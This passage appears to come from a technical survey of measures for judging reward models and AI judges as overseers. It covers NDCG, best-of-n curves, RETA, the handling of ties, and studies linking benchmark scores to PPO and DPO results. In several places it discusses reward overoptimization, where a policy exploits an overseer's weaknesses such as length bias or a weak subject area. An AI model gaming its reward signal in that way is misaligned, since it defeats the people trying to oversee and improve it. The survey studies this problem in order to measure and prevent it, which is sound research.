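*Normalized discounted cumulative gain* (NDCG) uses the whole range of grades. It converts each grade $g$ into a gain $G(g)$, discounts the gain by position, adds up the results and divides by the total for a perfect ranking:

$$\mathrm{NDCG}@k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} G(g_i)/\log_2(1+i)}{\text{the same sum for the perfect ranking}}$$

A common choice for the gain is $2^g - 1$, which McSherry and Najork (2008) use in their account of search engine measures, *Computing Information Retrieval Performance Measures Efficiently in the Presence of Tied Scores*. The choice affects the result a great deal. These are the values for all eight outputs:

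| Gain | A | B | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^g − 1, with grades from 1 to 8 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 2^g − 1, with the same grades divided by 8 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| The grade itself | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

The best output is worth about four times as much as the one graded 6 under the first gain, but only a third more under the last. Dividing the grades by 8 raises A's result from 0.75 to 0.94, even though the experts' opinions are unchanged. An NDCG of 0.95 is also less impressive than it sounds when a random order averages 0.84. Anyone who reports NDCG should therefore state the gain and the value for a random order.

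NDCG's discount is a poor match for selection. It gives the second position 63% of the weight of the first, and the third position 50%. In the earlier estimate of best-of-16 from a pool of 32, each position had only about half the weight of the one above it. If we replace the discount with those selection weights and use the grade as the gain, the numerator becomes the estimated quality of the best-of-16 pick. If we know how strong the selection will be, that estimate is easier to interpret than NDCG and doesn't depend on an arbitrary discount.

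### The best-of-n curve

Plotting this estimate for every $n$ up to the size of the pool gives the best-of-n curve. For the eight outputs it looks like this:

| n | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 4.50 | 5.86 | 6.49 | 6.29 | 6.00 |
| Overseer B | 4.50 | 5.86 | 7.20 | 7.71 | 8.00 |
| Perfect selection | 4.50 | 6.00 | 7.20 | 7.71 | 8.00 |

A's curve peaks at four draws and then falls, because larger groups more often include the overrated output graded 6. Someone who had to use A could draw four outputs instead of eight.

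Frick and colleagues summarise each curve, which in their benchmark runs up to 32 draws, by its maximum and by its end score at $n=32$. The maximum is the best result the overseer could give if someone knew the right $n$ in advance, and it barely reflects overoptimization. A fall from the maximum to the end score shows that selection has gone too far. For A the two figures are 6.49 and 6.00. These are some of their results for answers written by Claude 3 Haiku, as the share of selected answers that were correct, averaged over five benchmarks:

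| Reward model | Maximum | End score |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.633 | 0.605 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.620 | 0.592 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.565 | 0.485 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.565 | 0.462 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 0.560 | 0.531 |

The last three reward models have almost the same maximum, but their end scores differ by up to seven points. The result also depends on the policy. InternLM2-7B-Reward lost ten points on Haiku's answers but less than three on Llama-3-8B's, where it peaked at 0.608 and ended at 0.581.

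A small gap between the two figures may be only noise, because the winner's curse makes the maximum slightly too high and the end score is based on a single pick per prompt. To check for this, a tester can find the best $n$ on half of the prompts and compare it with $n=32$ on the other half.

The third summary in the benchmark is the squared difference between the grade of the overseer's pick and the best grade available, averaged over all values of $n$. With pass/fail grades, the difference is 1 when the overseer picks a wrong answer although a correct one was available, and 0 otherwise, so the average is the rate of avoidable failures. On answers by Gemma-2-9B, this rate was 9% for Athene-RM-70B and 24% for a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel.

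### RETA

Chen and colleagues object that a best-of-n curve relies too heavily on one output per prompt. They found that judging reward models by their second choices instead of their first changed the results drastically. One of them came ninth of ten on the reciprocal rank of its first choices and second of ten on that of its second choices. Their alternative, *reliability at η* (RETA), averages the reference grades of the top share $\eta$ of outputs by score, divides by the average grade of all outputs for that prompt, and then averages over prompts:

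$$\mathrm{RETA}(\eta) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \frac{\text{average grade of the top } \eta \text{ by score for } q}{\text{average grade of all outputs for } q}$$

A value of 1 means that the overseer does no better than random. For the eight outputs:

| η | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 1.44 | 1.56 | 1.44 | 1.33 |
| Overseer B | 1.44 | 1.56 | 1.67 | 1.78 |

For a good overseer, the value keeps rising as $\eta$ shrinks. A's value falls once $\eta$ is below 3/8, where the order of its top three outputs begins to matter. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in real reward models. The small Deberta-0.3B did better than Starling-7B when the average covered more than a third of the answers, but Deberta's value declined as $\eta$ approached zero. The researchers suggest using the curve to choose what share of the answers to select from.

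Their main results use $\eta = 1/4$, which is fairly mild selection. The top quarter of outputs has an average percentile of 87.5, the same as a best-of-7 pick. In general, the top $\eta = 2/(n+1)$ of outputs has the same average percentile as a best-of-n pick, so someone planning best-of-16 should look at about the top eighth, and someone planning best-of-64 at about the top thirty-second.

The values can also make large differences look small. At $\eta = 1/4$, Starling-7B scored 1.063 and Pythia-1.4B scored 1.032, but perfect ranking would have scored only 1.184. Starling-7B therefore achieved 34% of the possible improvement over 1, and Pythia-1.4B achieved 17%.

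Dividing by the prompt's average grade makes the result depend less on which prompts are in the test, but it requires grades with a meaningful zero. If the experts in our example had graded from 11 to 18 instead of 1 to 8, A's value at $\eta=1/4$ would drop from 1.44 to 1.14. With pass/fail grades, hard prompts can also dominate the average across prompts. If one answer in 32 is correct and the overseer places it in the top quarter, that prompt contributes 4, while a prompt with 28 correct answers out of 32 can contribute at most 1.14. Subtracting the prompt's average instead of dividing by it avoids both problems.

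The instability that Chen and colleagues found is a good reason to test more prompts, but not necessarily to stop measuring the top-scored output. If a system will keep only the top-scored answer out of 256, only that answer's quality affects users. Estimates for a smaller $n$ already average over some of the other outputs. When best-of-16 is estimated from a pool of 256, the top-scored output gets only about 6% of the weight.

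### Near-equal answers and rare disasters

Top-1 accuracy penalizes a pick that is almost the best as much as a bad one. A more lenient version counts a pick as correct if the gap between its score and the best score is too small for experts to distinguish reliably. If two experts' scores for the same answer typically differ by 0.05, a pick that scores 0.03 below the best shouldn't count as a mistake.

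Near-equal answers distort recovery for a different reason. Suppose the four answers to one prompt have grades of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70, and the overseer picks one of the 0.70s. Its recovery on that prompt is −33%, though it lost only 0.01. On a second prompt, with grades of 0.90, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, it picks the best answer and recovers 100%. Averaging the two percentages gives 33%. Averaging the gains before dividing, as Landesberg does, gives 97%, which better reflects how little the first prompt matters. This method can also include prompts whose answers all have the same grade, for which the percentage is undefined.

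If the answers are nearly equal on *most* prompts, neither method helps. When perfect selection could gain only 0.02 over a random pick, an error of 0.01 in the overseer's measured gain changes recovery by 50 percentage points. In that case, it is better to report the gain itself and conclude that selection can add little on this test. Even when the answers differ, estimating recovery precisely takes many prompts. When Landesberg used labels for about a tenth of the 5,000 prompts instead of all of them, the 95% interval widened from 18.8–23.2% to 17.3–29.1%.

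An average can also hide a few terrible picks. For example, two overseers might each pick one output for each of ten prompts, choosing from eight outputs graded 8 (best) to 1 (worst). The first picks the best output nine times and the worst once. The second picks the output graded 8 three times and the one graded 7 seven times. Both have an average grade of 7.3 and a recovery of 80%, but the first has a top-1 accuracy of 90% and the second only 30%. The second overseer is still the better one if the worst output does serious harm, such as telling a patient to ignore a heart attack.

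The tester should therefore set a minimum grade in advance and report the share of top-scored outputs that fall below it. This share is one minus precision, counting an output as correct if it meets the minimum. The tester should also report an upper limit on the true failure rate, since ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 top-scored outputs without a failure. The average grade of the worst 5% of these outputs shows how serious the bad cases are, and reading the ten worst in full often reveals what they have in common. Reporting the weakest subject area separately also helps because, as Frick and colleagues point out, a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

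### How ties change the figures

A third overseer, C, gives the best three of the eight outputs the same top score and ranks the other five correctly. Its results depend on how the computation orders the three tied outputs:

| Measure | Worst order | Average over all orders | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Recovery, best-of-8 | 43% | 71% | 100% |
| Precision at 2 | 50% | 67% | 100% |
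| Reciprocal rank of the best output | 0.33 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| NDCG, gain 2^g − 1 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| RETA at 1/4 | 1.44 | 1.56 | 1.67 |

Many sorting functions leave tied items in the order the file lists them. If the file lists the outputs from best to worst grade, C appears perfect, and if it lists them from worst to best, C gets the same results as A.

Ties have affected real comparisons of search systems. McSherry and Najork found that reordering tied results could change which of several scoring functions looked better. *Repeatability Corner Cases in Document Ranking* (2018) describes a tweet-search competition in which many results had equal scores and showing the newest first improved measured performance. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024), which studies a measure of similarity between two rankings, reports that ordering tied documents by ID inflates the similarity,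 because both rankings then put them in the same order. The same inflation can happen when an overseer's scores and the reference grades both contain ties and one program sorts both lists.

*Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* (2026) lists four standard remedies: report results only for whole blocks of tied items, break ties by some arbitrary rule, simulate many random orders, or calculate the average over all orders exactly. The exact average is usually best, since it is reproducible and gives the overseer no credit for distinctions it didn't make. McSherry and Najork derived formulas for it that take hardly longer to compute than the ordinary ones. For precision, suppose the cutoff $k$ falls inside a block of $m$ tied outputs, of which $v$ are good, and $t$ outputs rank above the block, of which $R$ are good. Then

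$$P@k = \frac{1}{k}\left(R + (k-t)\,\frac{v}{m}\right)$$

With C and $k=2$, nothing ranks above the block, and two of its three outputs are good, so the result is $\frac{1}{2} \times 2 \times \frac{2}{3} = 67\%$. Every output in a block gets the block's average gain for NDCG, and the block's average grade for best-of-n and RETA. *PRAM* (2026), a paper on multimodal models, gives a formula for top-1 accuracy that reduces to 1 divided by the number of outputs that share the top score if the best output is among them, and to 0 otherwise. If several outputs share the highest *reference* grade, picking any of them should count as correct, because otherwise even a perfect overseer would seem to make mistakes.

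A single average doesn't show how much the result depends on luck. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) recommends also reporting the range between the best and worst orders, and the difference between the average and the figure the existing code produces. For C's recovery, the average would be 71%, with a range of 43% to 100%.

Pairwise measures can hide ties. If an overseer gives seven of the eight outputs the same score and the worst one a lower score, it is 100% accurate on the pairs it orders. But its tau-b, a version of Kendall's correlation that corrects for ties, is 0.5, and its best-of-8 recovery is 14%. Landesberg's main judge was right on 67.6% of the pairs whose outputs it scored differently, but on only 55.2% of all pairs when each tie counted as half right.

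The exact average assumes that the finished system will choose at random among tied outputs. If it will use another rule, such as one based on answer length, the test must use that rule too. When Landesberg adjusted five judges' scores for length, which broke many ties, recovery rose by 2.6 points on average, while accuracy on pairs with different scores fell by 3.7 points. A weak connection between the new choices and quality would explain both results. Breaking ties correctly a little more than half the time improves the picks, but it also adds difficult pairs to those on which accuracy is measured. Landesberg takes the fall in accuracy to mean that the new choices didn't follow quality, but in that case recovery shouldn't have risen, because random choices don't follow quality either. Training with a length-based rule would also teach the policy to write answers of whatever length the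 rule favours.

### What to report

For best-of-n, four figures cover most of what a decision needs:

- **The best-of-n curve**, in units of the reference grade, up to at least the planned $n$ and with an interval for each point. A random pick and perfect selection belong on the same plot. It shows the quality to expect and whether fewer draws would do better.
- **Recovery at the planned $n$**, as a ratio of averages. It shows how much a better overseer could still add, which the curve for one overseer alone doesn't.
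- **The share of picks below the minimum grade**, with its upper limit and the worst examples.
- **The share of prompts with a tie for first place**, and the rule for breaking it. If that share is high, a finer scale or direct comparisons might improve selection without a new overseer.

Landesberg's minimum set instead consists of the overall correlation, the within-prompt correlation, recovery and top-1 accuracy. The two correlations help explain a poor result but add little to the decision once the quality of the picks is known. Top-1 accuracy is mainly useful where meaningful grades aren't available.

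Reinforcement learning needs a broader set because it uses more of the ranking. If GRPO changes an output's probability in proportion to how many standard deviations its score is from the group's average, the first small update improves a prompt's average grade in proportion to the correlation between scores and grades for that prompt. If their scores are evenly spaced, A and B both have a correlation of 0.905, so they are equally useful at the start. B does better once training has moved further. With scores from 0 to 1, the ideal policy for $\beta = 1$ has an average grade of 5.14 with A and 5.19 with B. For $\beta = 0.1$, the averages are 6.25 and 7.68.

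A small set for reinforcement learning would therefore contain:

- **The within-prompt correlation** on randomly chosen outputs, which describes the first updates, and the share of groups in which all scores are equal, from which GRPO learns nothing.
- **The average grade at several depths**, for example the top half, quarter, eighth and thirty-second by score, each minus the prompt's average. The strength of selection in a run is hard to predict, so one depth isn't enough. If the figures stop rising at some depth, training that goes further will probably stop helping.
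- **The share of excellent outputs that score below their group's average.** GRPO would make these less likely. The random part of the expert grades provides the estimate.
- **The share of top-scored outputs below the minimum grade**, overall and in the weakest subject area. Training reinforces several outputs in each group, so this should cover all of those and not just the first.

These recommendations follow from how the algorithms use scores. Frick and colleagues suggest that the maximum and end score may matter mainly for algorithms prone to overoptimization. Chen and colleagues leave studying the link between RETA and training results to future work.

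## Checking whether a measure predicts the result of training

To check whether a measure predicts the result of training, researchers compute it for several overseers, optimize a policy against each, and see whether the overseers that scored better on the measure produced better policies. Each overseer requires a training run and adds only one data point, so the studies below trained policies against at most seventeen overseers. One study also used best-of-n, which needs no training, and compared 113 overseers.

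### Ten reward models, each in turn the reference

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, avoided the cost of human grades by using one reward model as the reference for judging another. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 105,000 preference pairs, after reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each of the ten served in turn as the reference, with the other nine as overseers, which gives 90 combinations. They optimized the same Llama model against every reward model, both with best-of-1,280 and with PPO without a KL penalty. The 2,733 prompts came from RewardBench, a public test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers to a prompt.

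Their measure of the outcome, the *normalised drop ratio* (NDR), applies the idea of recovery to whole policies:

$$\mathrm{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{overseer}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{reference}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

$J$ is the average reference grade of a policy's outputs, and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. The other two policies are optimized in the same way, one against the overseer and the other against the reference. For example, if the average grade starts at 0.50 and rises to 0.68 with the overseer and 0.80 with the reference, the NDR is 60%. A higher ratio is better, despite the name.

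For best-of-n, the NDR equals recovery, because the starting policy amounts to a random pick and selection by the reference is perfect selection. For reinforcement learning, the denominator comes from a real training run rather than a theoretical maximum. The ratio can therefore exceed 100% if that run goes badly, and it includes noise from two runs.

Accuracy on RewardBench's pairs forecast the NDR moderately well:

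| Link between accuracy and NDR | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Reciprocal rank of the most accurate overseer's policy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The Kendall figures mean that the more accurate of two overseers gave the better result about 83% of the time for best-of-n and 73% of the time for PPO. The last row shows what happens when someone picks the most accurate of the nine overseers. Picking one at random would give an average of 0.31, so accuracy was clearly useful, but the most accurate overseer often wasn't the one that gave the best result. Overseers with similar accuracy also produced policies of quite different quality.

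The 90 combinations reuse the same ten reward models, so they contain much less information than 90 independent trials. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues ran PPO with the same reward models and several KL penalties, including the penalty of zero used in the main experiment. At zero, the Spearman correlation was 0.48, compared with 0.61 there. They don't explain the difference, but it gives an idea of the noise. With a penalty of 0.05, the correlation rose to 0.67, while the reciprocal rank fell from 0.52 to 0.40.

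The researchers also used best-of-n to test two ways an overseer can go wrong besides reversed labels. They trained reward models of different sizes on the same data, and reward models of the same kind on different amounts of data. Accuracy predicted the outcome much less well when the amount of data varied, possibly because those reward models were so similar.

### Which comparisons forecast which method

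The theory behind *Chasing the Tail* implies that comparisons among the best outputs should be the most informative. To check this, Wen and colleagues ranked the answers to each prompt by reference score, divided the ranking into bins, and built test sets of pairs whose better answer came from one bin and worse answer from another. Accuracy on pairs of a high-ranked and a middling answer best predicted the outcome of PPO, while accuracy on pairs of a middling and a low-ranked answer best predicted the outcome of best-of-n.

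They suggest that PPO optimizes harder than best-of-1,280 and so reaches the region where the order of good answers matters. That may be true of PPO, but best-of-1,280 also optimizes hard. Half of its selections come from the top 0.05% of outputs, so by the same reasoning, high-ranked answers should be the most informative there too. They also bin answers by the reference's ranking, so they test the highest-quality answers rather than the highest-scoring ones. The PPO result therefore fits the theory, but the experiment as a whole doesn't confirm it.

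The source of the test answers made less difference than one might expect. When all the answers came from Llama-3-8B, the policy under optimization, accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.65 with the PPO outcome. Answers from three other models gave 0.53 to 0.60, and RewardBench's original mixture gave 0.61. For best-of-n, the policy's own answers gave the lowest correlation, 0.64, against 0.75 for the original mixture. Wen and colleagues conclude that a test doesn't need the policy's own outputs to rank overseers well. But ranking overseers is easier than predicting how well one will do. Landesberg's deliberately unhelpful answers more than tripled a judge's apparent recovery, and a test that inflates every overseer's figure in this way can still rank them correctly.

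The choice of prompts mattered more, and its effect differed between the two methods. For best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics prompts, while accuracy on other subjects correlated at 0.34 or less. For PPO, accuracy on mathematics predicted the mathematics outcome less well than accuracy on any other subject did, with a correlation of 0.15. This is probably because PPO trains one policy on all subjects at once, so an error on safety prompts can change how the policy answers a mathematics problem. Rewriting more of the test prompts also steadily weakened the prediction for PPO, which is a good reason to test on prompts like those in the training set.

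### Measures of the top against plain accuracy

Wen and colleagues also compared measures directly. They gave each prompt five answers, computed ten measures of agreement between overseer and reference, and correlated each with the NDR. These are the Spearman correlations for most of them:

| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one pair per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy, all ten pairs per prompt | 0.656 | 0.671 |
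| Kendall correlation | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Recovery at best-of-5 | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.650 | 0.675 |
| NDCG | 0.655 | 0.658 |
| ξ correlation | 0.677 | 0.688 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Using five answers instead of two improved the prediction slightly with every ranking measure. But the three measures that give extra weight to the top-ranked answers (recovery, reciprocal rank and NDCG) did no better than the Kendall correlation, which treats all pairs alike. ξ, a newer rank correlation that also gives the top no special weight, scored highest. However, most of these figures typically moved by 0.01 to 0.05 when the researchers drew new test answers, so the differences among the ranking measures mean little. Calibration error, which measures how far an overseer's confidence is from what it should be, barely predicted the result of training.

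This is evidence against measures that focus on the highest-scored outputs, but it isn't a demanding test of them. The best of five answers represents only the top fifth of the ranking, while best-of-1,280 selects from much higher up. Reversing labels at random may also produce overseers that differ mainly in how noisy they are, in which case every sensible measure would rank them in the same order.

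The normal distribution makes this exact. If scores equal quality plus independent noise, and both are normal, pairwise accuracy $A$ and the correlation $r$ determine each other:

$$A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

An accuracy of 70% corresponds to $r = 0.59$, 80% to 0.81 and 90% to 0.95. In this case recovery equals $r$ at every $n$, so we can work out the result of any amount of selection from the accuracy alone, without separately measuring accuracy on the outputs the overseer scores highest.

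Wen and colleagues made the same assumptions to predict how much of a rise in score would be real, but their best-of-n results differed greatly from the prediction for several combinations of reference and overseer. Quality hardly dropped as selection became stronger when the reference was trained on unaltered labels, but it dropped noticeably for nearly every overseer when 15% of the reference's training labels were reversed. Some combinations in the two groups had similar accuracy, so accuracy did not show which overseers would lead to overoptimization. However, five answers per prompt may be too few for any measure to show this.

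They also found that, for a fixed total number of answers, having more answers per prompt was generally better than having more prompts, though the advantage was smaller in large test sets. When they instead fixed the number of noisy pairwise judgments that annotators would have to make, more answers per prompt still helped for best-of-n but gave no significant advantage for PPO.

### Benchmarks that ask for the best of several answers

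Several newer benchmarks have the overseer choose among several answers instead of two. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) included both formats in *RMB*. They took real users' prompts from 49 kinds of situation, collected answers from 14 language models and had GPT-4 grade them. In the best-of-n format, an overseer passes an item only if it ranks the best answer above each of at least two worse ones. For helpfulness, GPT-4o got 81.5% of the pairs right but only 63.9% of the larger sets. Much of that drop follows from the stricter passing rule, since an overseer that is right on 81.5% of independent comparisons would get two in a row right 66% of the time.

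To check the benchmark, Zhou and colleagues had reward models choose among five answers to each prompt from three other benchmarks. They report that scores on the best-of-n format "generally" correlated better with the results than scores on pairs did, and that RewardBench scores correlated poorly. This is only modest support for measuring accuracy on the highest-scored outputs, because the best-of-n format and the check both involve choosing the best of several answers, so a correlation should be expected. They did no reinforcement learning, which they considered too slow and unstable, and they left out general-purpose models acting as judges.

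Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one answer over another in a fixed set of pairs. For each of 8,000 prompts, the starting model wrote 16 answers. The answer the reward model scored highest became the preferred one in the pair, and the other came from a random position in the reward model's ranking. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes comparing models whose names were hidden.

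The best trained model scored 1,216 on the site's scale and the worst 1,172, so people would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. The untrained model scored 1,178, higher than four of the nine trained models, though the intervals overlap. Pairwise accuracy on votes that people had cast between answers from 20 other models best predicted the trained models' scores, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers scored each reward model mainly on the kinds of prompt it judged least accurately.

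The maximum and end score of the best-of-n curve predicted these results less well. InternLM2-7B-Reward's score on Claude 3 Haiku's answers had fallen ten points from its maximum by the end of the curve, yet it trained the third-best policy. Frick and colleagues suggest that these measures may be irrelevant to DPO because DPO never samples from the policy as it changes. How well a reward model ranked the 20 language models overall was an even worse predictor, with almost no correlation with the quality of the policies the reward models trained, so an overseer that ranks models well for a leaderboard may be a poor choice for training.

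With nine data points, though, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also tried many combinations of measure and subject, so the highest correlation they found is probably an overestimate because of the winner's curse. The ranking of measures could easily change with nine other reward models.

### RewardBench 2 and the lineage of the reward model

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) provide the largest comparison. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them new, and the overseer usually has to find the one good answer among four. They tested 113 reward models on it, then used each to choose among 16 answers written by Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model, on seven sets of tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 result was 0.87, with an interval of about 0.82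 to 0.91. They chose a fairly weak model to write the answers because stronger ones got so many right that the choice among answers made little difference.

For 17 of the reward models, they also trained the same Tulu model with PPO. Its average on nine tasks before training was 54.1.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the Tulu family, trained on data that included the PPO prompts' source | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
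| Three like these, but trained on reversed preferences | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two from the Tulu family, trained on other prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

In the first row, a 19-point difference in benchmark score had almost no effect on the result of PPO. The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at selecting outputs, but policies trained against them barely improved. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same base model, so even this fairly small difference in lineage was enough to make training ineffective. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a smaller KL penalty. They report the same pattern for other reward model benchmarks, including RewardBench and the one by Frick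 and colleagues.

Calculations from the published figures show that the overall correlation depends heavily on which reward models the study includes. Across all 17, the benchmark score has a correlation of 0.72 with the PPO result. Without the three trained on reversed preferences, which nobody would use, the correlation is −0.72. Lineage and training prompts cause most of the negative correlation, so it doesn't mean that accuracy does harm. But a study can get a high correlation simply by including a few terrible overseers.

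Even the best-of-16 result predicts the PPO result poorly here. It directly measures how good the overseer's top-scored outputs are, and those outputs come from the same policy that PPO then trains. Yet among the 14 usable reward models, its correlation with the PPO result is about −0.54. This is the strongest evidence that success at selection need not carry over to reinforcement learning, although selection used prompts from the evaluation tasks and PPO used general training prompts.

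It is unclear why lineage matters so much. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour answers written by their own base model or its relatives, but they don't show that this causes the failure. They advise developers to apply the method behind a high-scoring reward model to their own model rather than reuse the finished reward model. Their PPO figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they would not show whether a policy trained against an overseer improved at first and later got worse.

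### Overoptimization as a yardstick

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tried to find something closer to training than a benchmark but cheaper than a training run. They worked only with mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, and used 14 published reward models. Their yardstick compares two curves that show how reward changes as best-of-n selection gets stronger, one for the reference, $f(x)$, and one for the overseer, $g(x)$, where $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence. The *degree of overoptimization* is the area between the curves as a share of the area under the reference's curve:

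$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

If the reference's curve is $x(1 - 0.1x)$, the overseer's is $x(1 - 0.3x)$ and $k$ is 2, then $\gamma$ is about 0.31. A perfect overseer has a $\gamma$ of 0. The measure takes a lot of computation, because each reward model has to score up to 1,024 answers to each of 500 problems, or up to 512,000 answers in total.

A low $\gamma$ correlated with good results for both best-of-64 and PPO. For PPO, $\gamma$ accounted for more than 70% of the variation between policies (squared correlation above 0.7). The reward models came from several developers, so a difference in lineage evidently doesn't always remove this correlation. Such a difference may matter less in mathematics than in the mixed tasks that Malik and colleagues used.

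Kim and colleagues then looked for a cheap test that would track $\gamma$, and compared 16 designs. These are the squared correlations for five of them, with answers by a mathematics model based on Mistral-7B:

| Good answers | Bad answers | Passing requires | Squared correlation with γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, by an untuned GPT-4 | Winning the comparison | 0.03 |
| One, by GPT-4o | One, by a random model | Winning the comparison | 0.82 |
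| One, by GPT-4o | Nine, by random models | Credit for each win | 0.85 |
| One, by GPT-4o | Nine, by random models | Beating all nine | 0.94 |
| Three, by random models | Three, by random models | Every good one beating every bad one | 0.94 |

RewardBench uses the first design for mathematics. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, and the step-by-step versions that GPT-4o wrote from them averaged 407. The untuned GPT-4 also tended to be wordy, so a reward model could pass by relying on length or style. Fixing this flaw accounts for most of the improvement in the table.

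The third and fourth rows use the same answers and differ only in the scoring rule. Giving credit only when the good answer beats all nine bad ones tracked $\gamma$ better than averaging the nine comparisons. It also did so with a second policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct (0.80 against 0.64). This is the clearest advantage for a top-focused measure in any of these studies. But $\gamma$ comes from best-of-n selection, so this evidence, like the earlier evidence, is mainly about choosing among outputs rather than training.

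The design that tracked $\gamma$ most closely was not the best predictor of PPO results. Its squared correlation with them was 0.74, while another design's was more than 0.83. Kim and colleagues take this as a case of Goodhart's law and advise using $\gamma$ as a tool rather than a goal. With only 14 reward models, a difference this small doesn't show much. But the results do suggest that a test with varied answers can predict PPO results about as well as $\gamma$ does, using a small fraction of the compute.

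### Why even a perfect ranking may not be enough

These measures all test how well the overseer ranks outputs, but reinforcement learning also depends on how much the scores vary. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that learning is slow when an overseer's scores vary little among the outputs the policy produces, even if the overseer ranks every output correctly. A less accurate overseer with more varied scores can therefore produce a better policy in the same number of training steps. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so a perfect ranking is always optimal for it.

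Suppose a policy is equally likely to write four answers, with true qualities of 1.0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0. Overseer P gives them scores of 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, which is a perfect ranking. Overseer Q gives them 0.9, 1.0, 0.1 and 0, so it confuses the best two. Plain policy gradient training, the simplest form of reinforcement learning, changes each answer's weight in proportion to how far its score is from the average. The first small update raises the policy's average quality in proportion to

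$$\sum_y \big(r(y) - \bar r\big)\big(q(y) - \bar q\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $q$ the quality. The sum is 0.019 for P and 0.81 for Q, so the less accurate overseer teaches about 43 times as fast.

In this example the problem is the scale of the scores, and rescaling fixes it. With GRPO, which usually measures scores in standard deviations from the group's average, Q's advantage in the first update shrinks from 43-fold to about 5%. The KL penalty also has to be adjusted to the scale of the scores. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy has an average quality of only 0.55 with P and 0.93 with Q. At $\beta = 0.002$, P's policy reaches 0.999, while Q's falls to 0.9 because it settles on the second-best answer.

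Rescaling doesn't help if the scores are noisy. If P's scores changed by 0.05 each time it regraded an answer, dividing by the standard deviation would enlarge the noise along with the differences. Rescaling also can't separate answers that have exactly the same score. A tester should therefore report how much scores vary between answers to the same prompt, and compare that with how much they vary when the overseer grades the same answer twice. Both figures have to come from the current policy's outputs, because an overseer may easily distinguish a weaker policy's answers but give nearly the same score to everything a better policy writes.

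*The Accuracy Paradox* (2024) reports an early case that seems to fit this objection. In experiments with small language models, moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than highly accurate ones. The results of Wen and colleagues count against explaining this by a general rule that accuracy becomes harmful beyond some point, since more accurate overseers tended to produce better policies with both methods. There is also no theoretical reason to expect such a rule, because an overseer whose scores matched the reference exactly would give the same training signal as the reference.

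Differences in the spread of scores are a more plausible explanation. Researchers could test this by rescaling every reward model's scores to the same variance within prompts, which wouldn't change accuracy, and then repeating the training. If the paradox disappeared, that would show the differences in spread had caused it.

Chance is a third possibility. If ten reward models are equally good for training, the most accurate one will produce the best policy only one time in ten. Among the nine similar reward models in the study by Malik and colleagues, the second-least accurate produced the best PPO result, but all nine results lie within 1.2 points of one another, so this is probably due to chance.

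### What a good figure justifies

Developers still usually decide whether to go ahead based on overall accuracy. *OSReward* (Sun and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark of judges for computer-use agents described earlier, cites an accuracy of about 90% as a working threshold, which its best judge roughly meets at 89.7%.

As with the pass/fail overseers described earlier, two judges can both meet that bar and still perform very differently in use. Suppose half the runs in a test set are successful. A lenient judge that accepts 15% of the failed runs and rejects 5% of the successful ones is 90% accurate, and so is a strict judge that accepts 5% of the failed runs and rejects 15% of the successful ones. On tasks that the policy completes only 10% of the time, 41% of the runs the lenient judge accepts are successful, compared with 65% for the strict judge. The acceptance rate for failed runs therefore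 needs its own bar.

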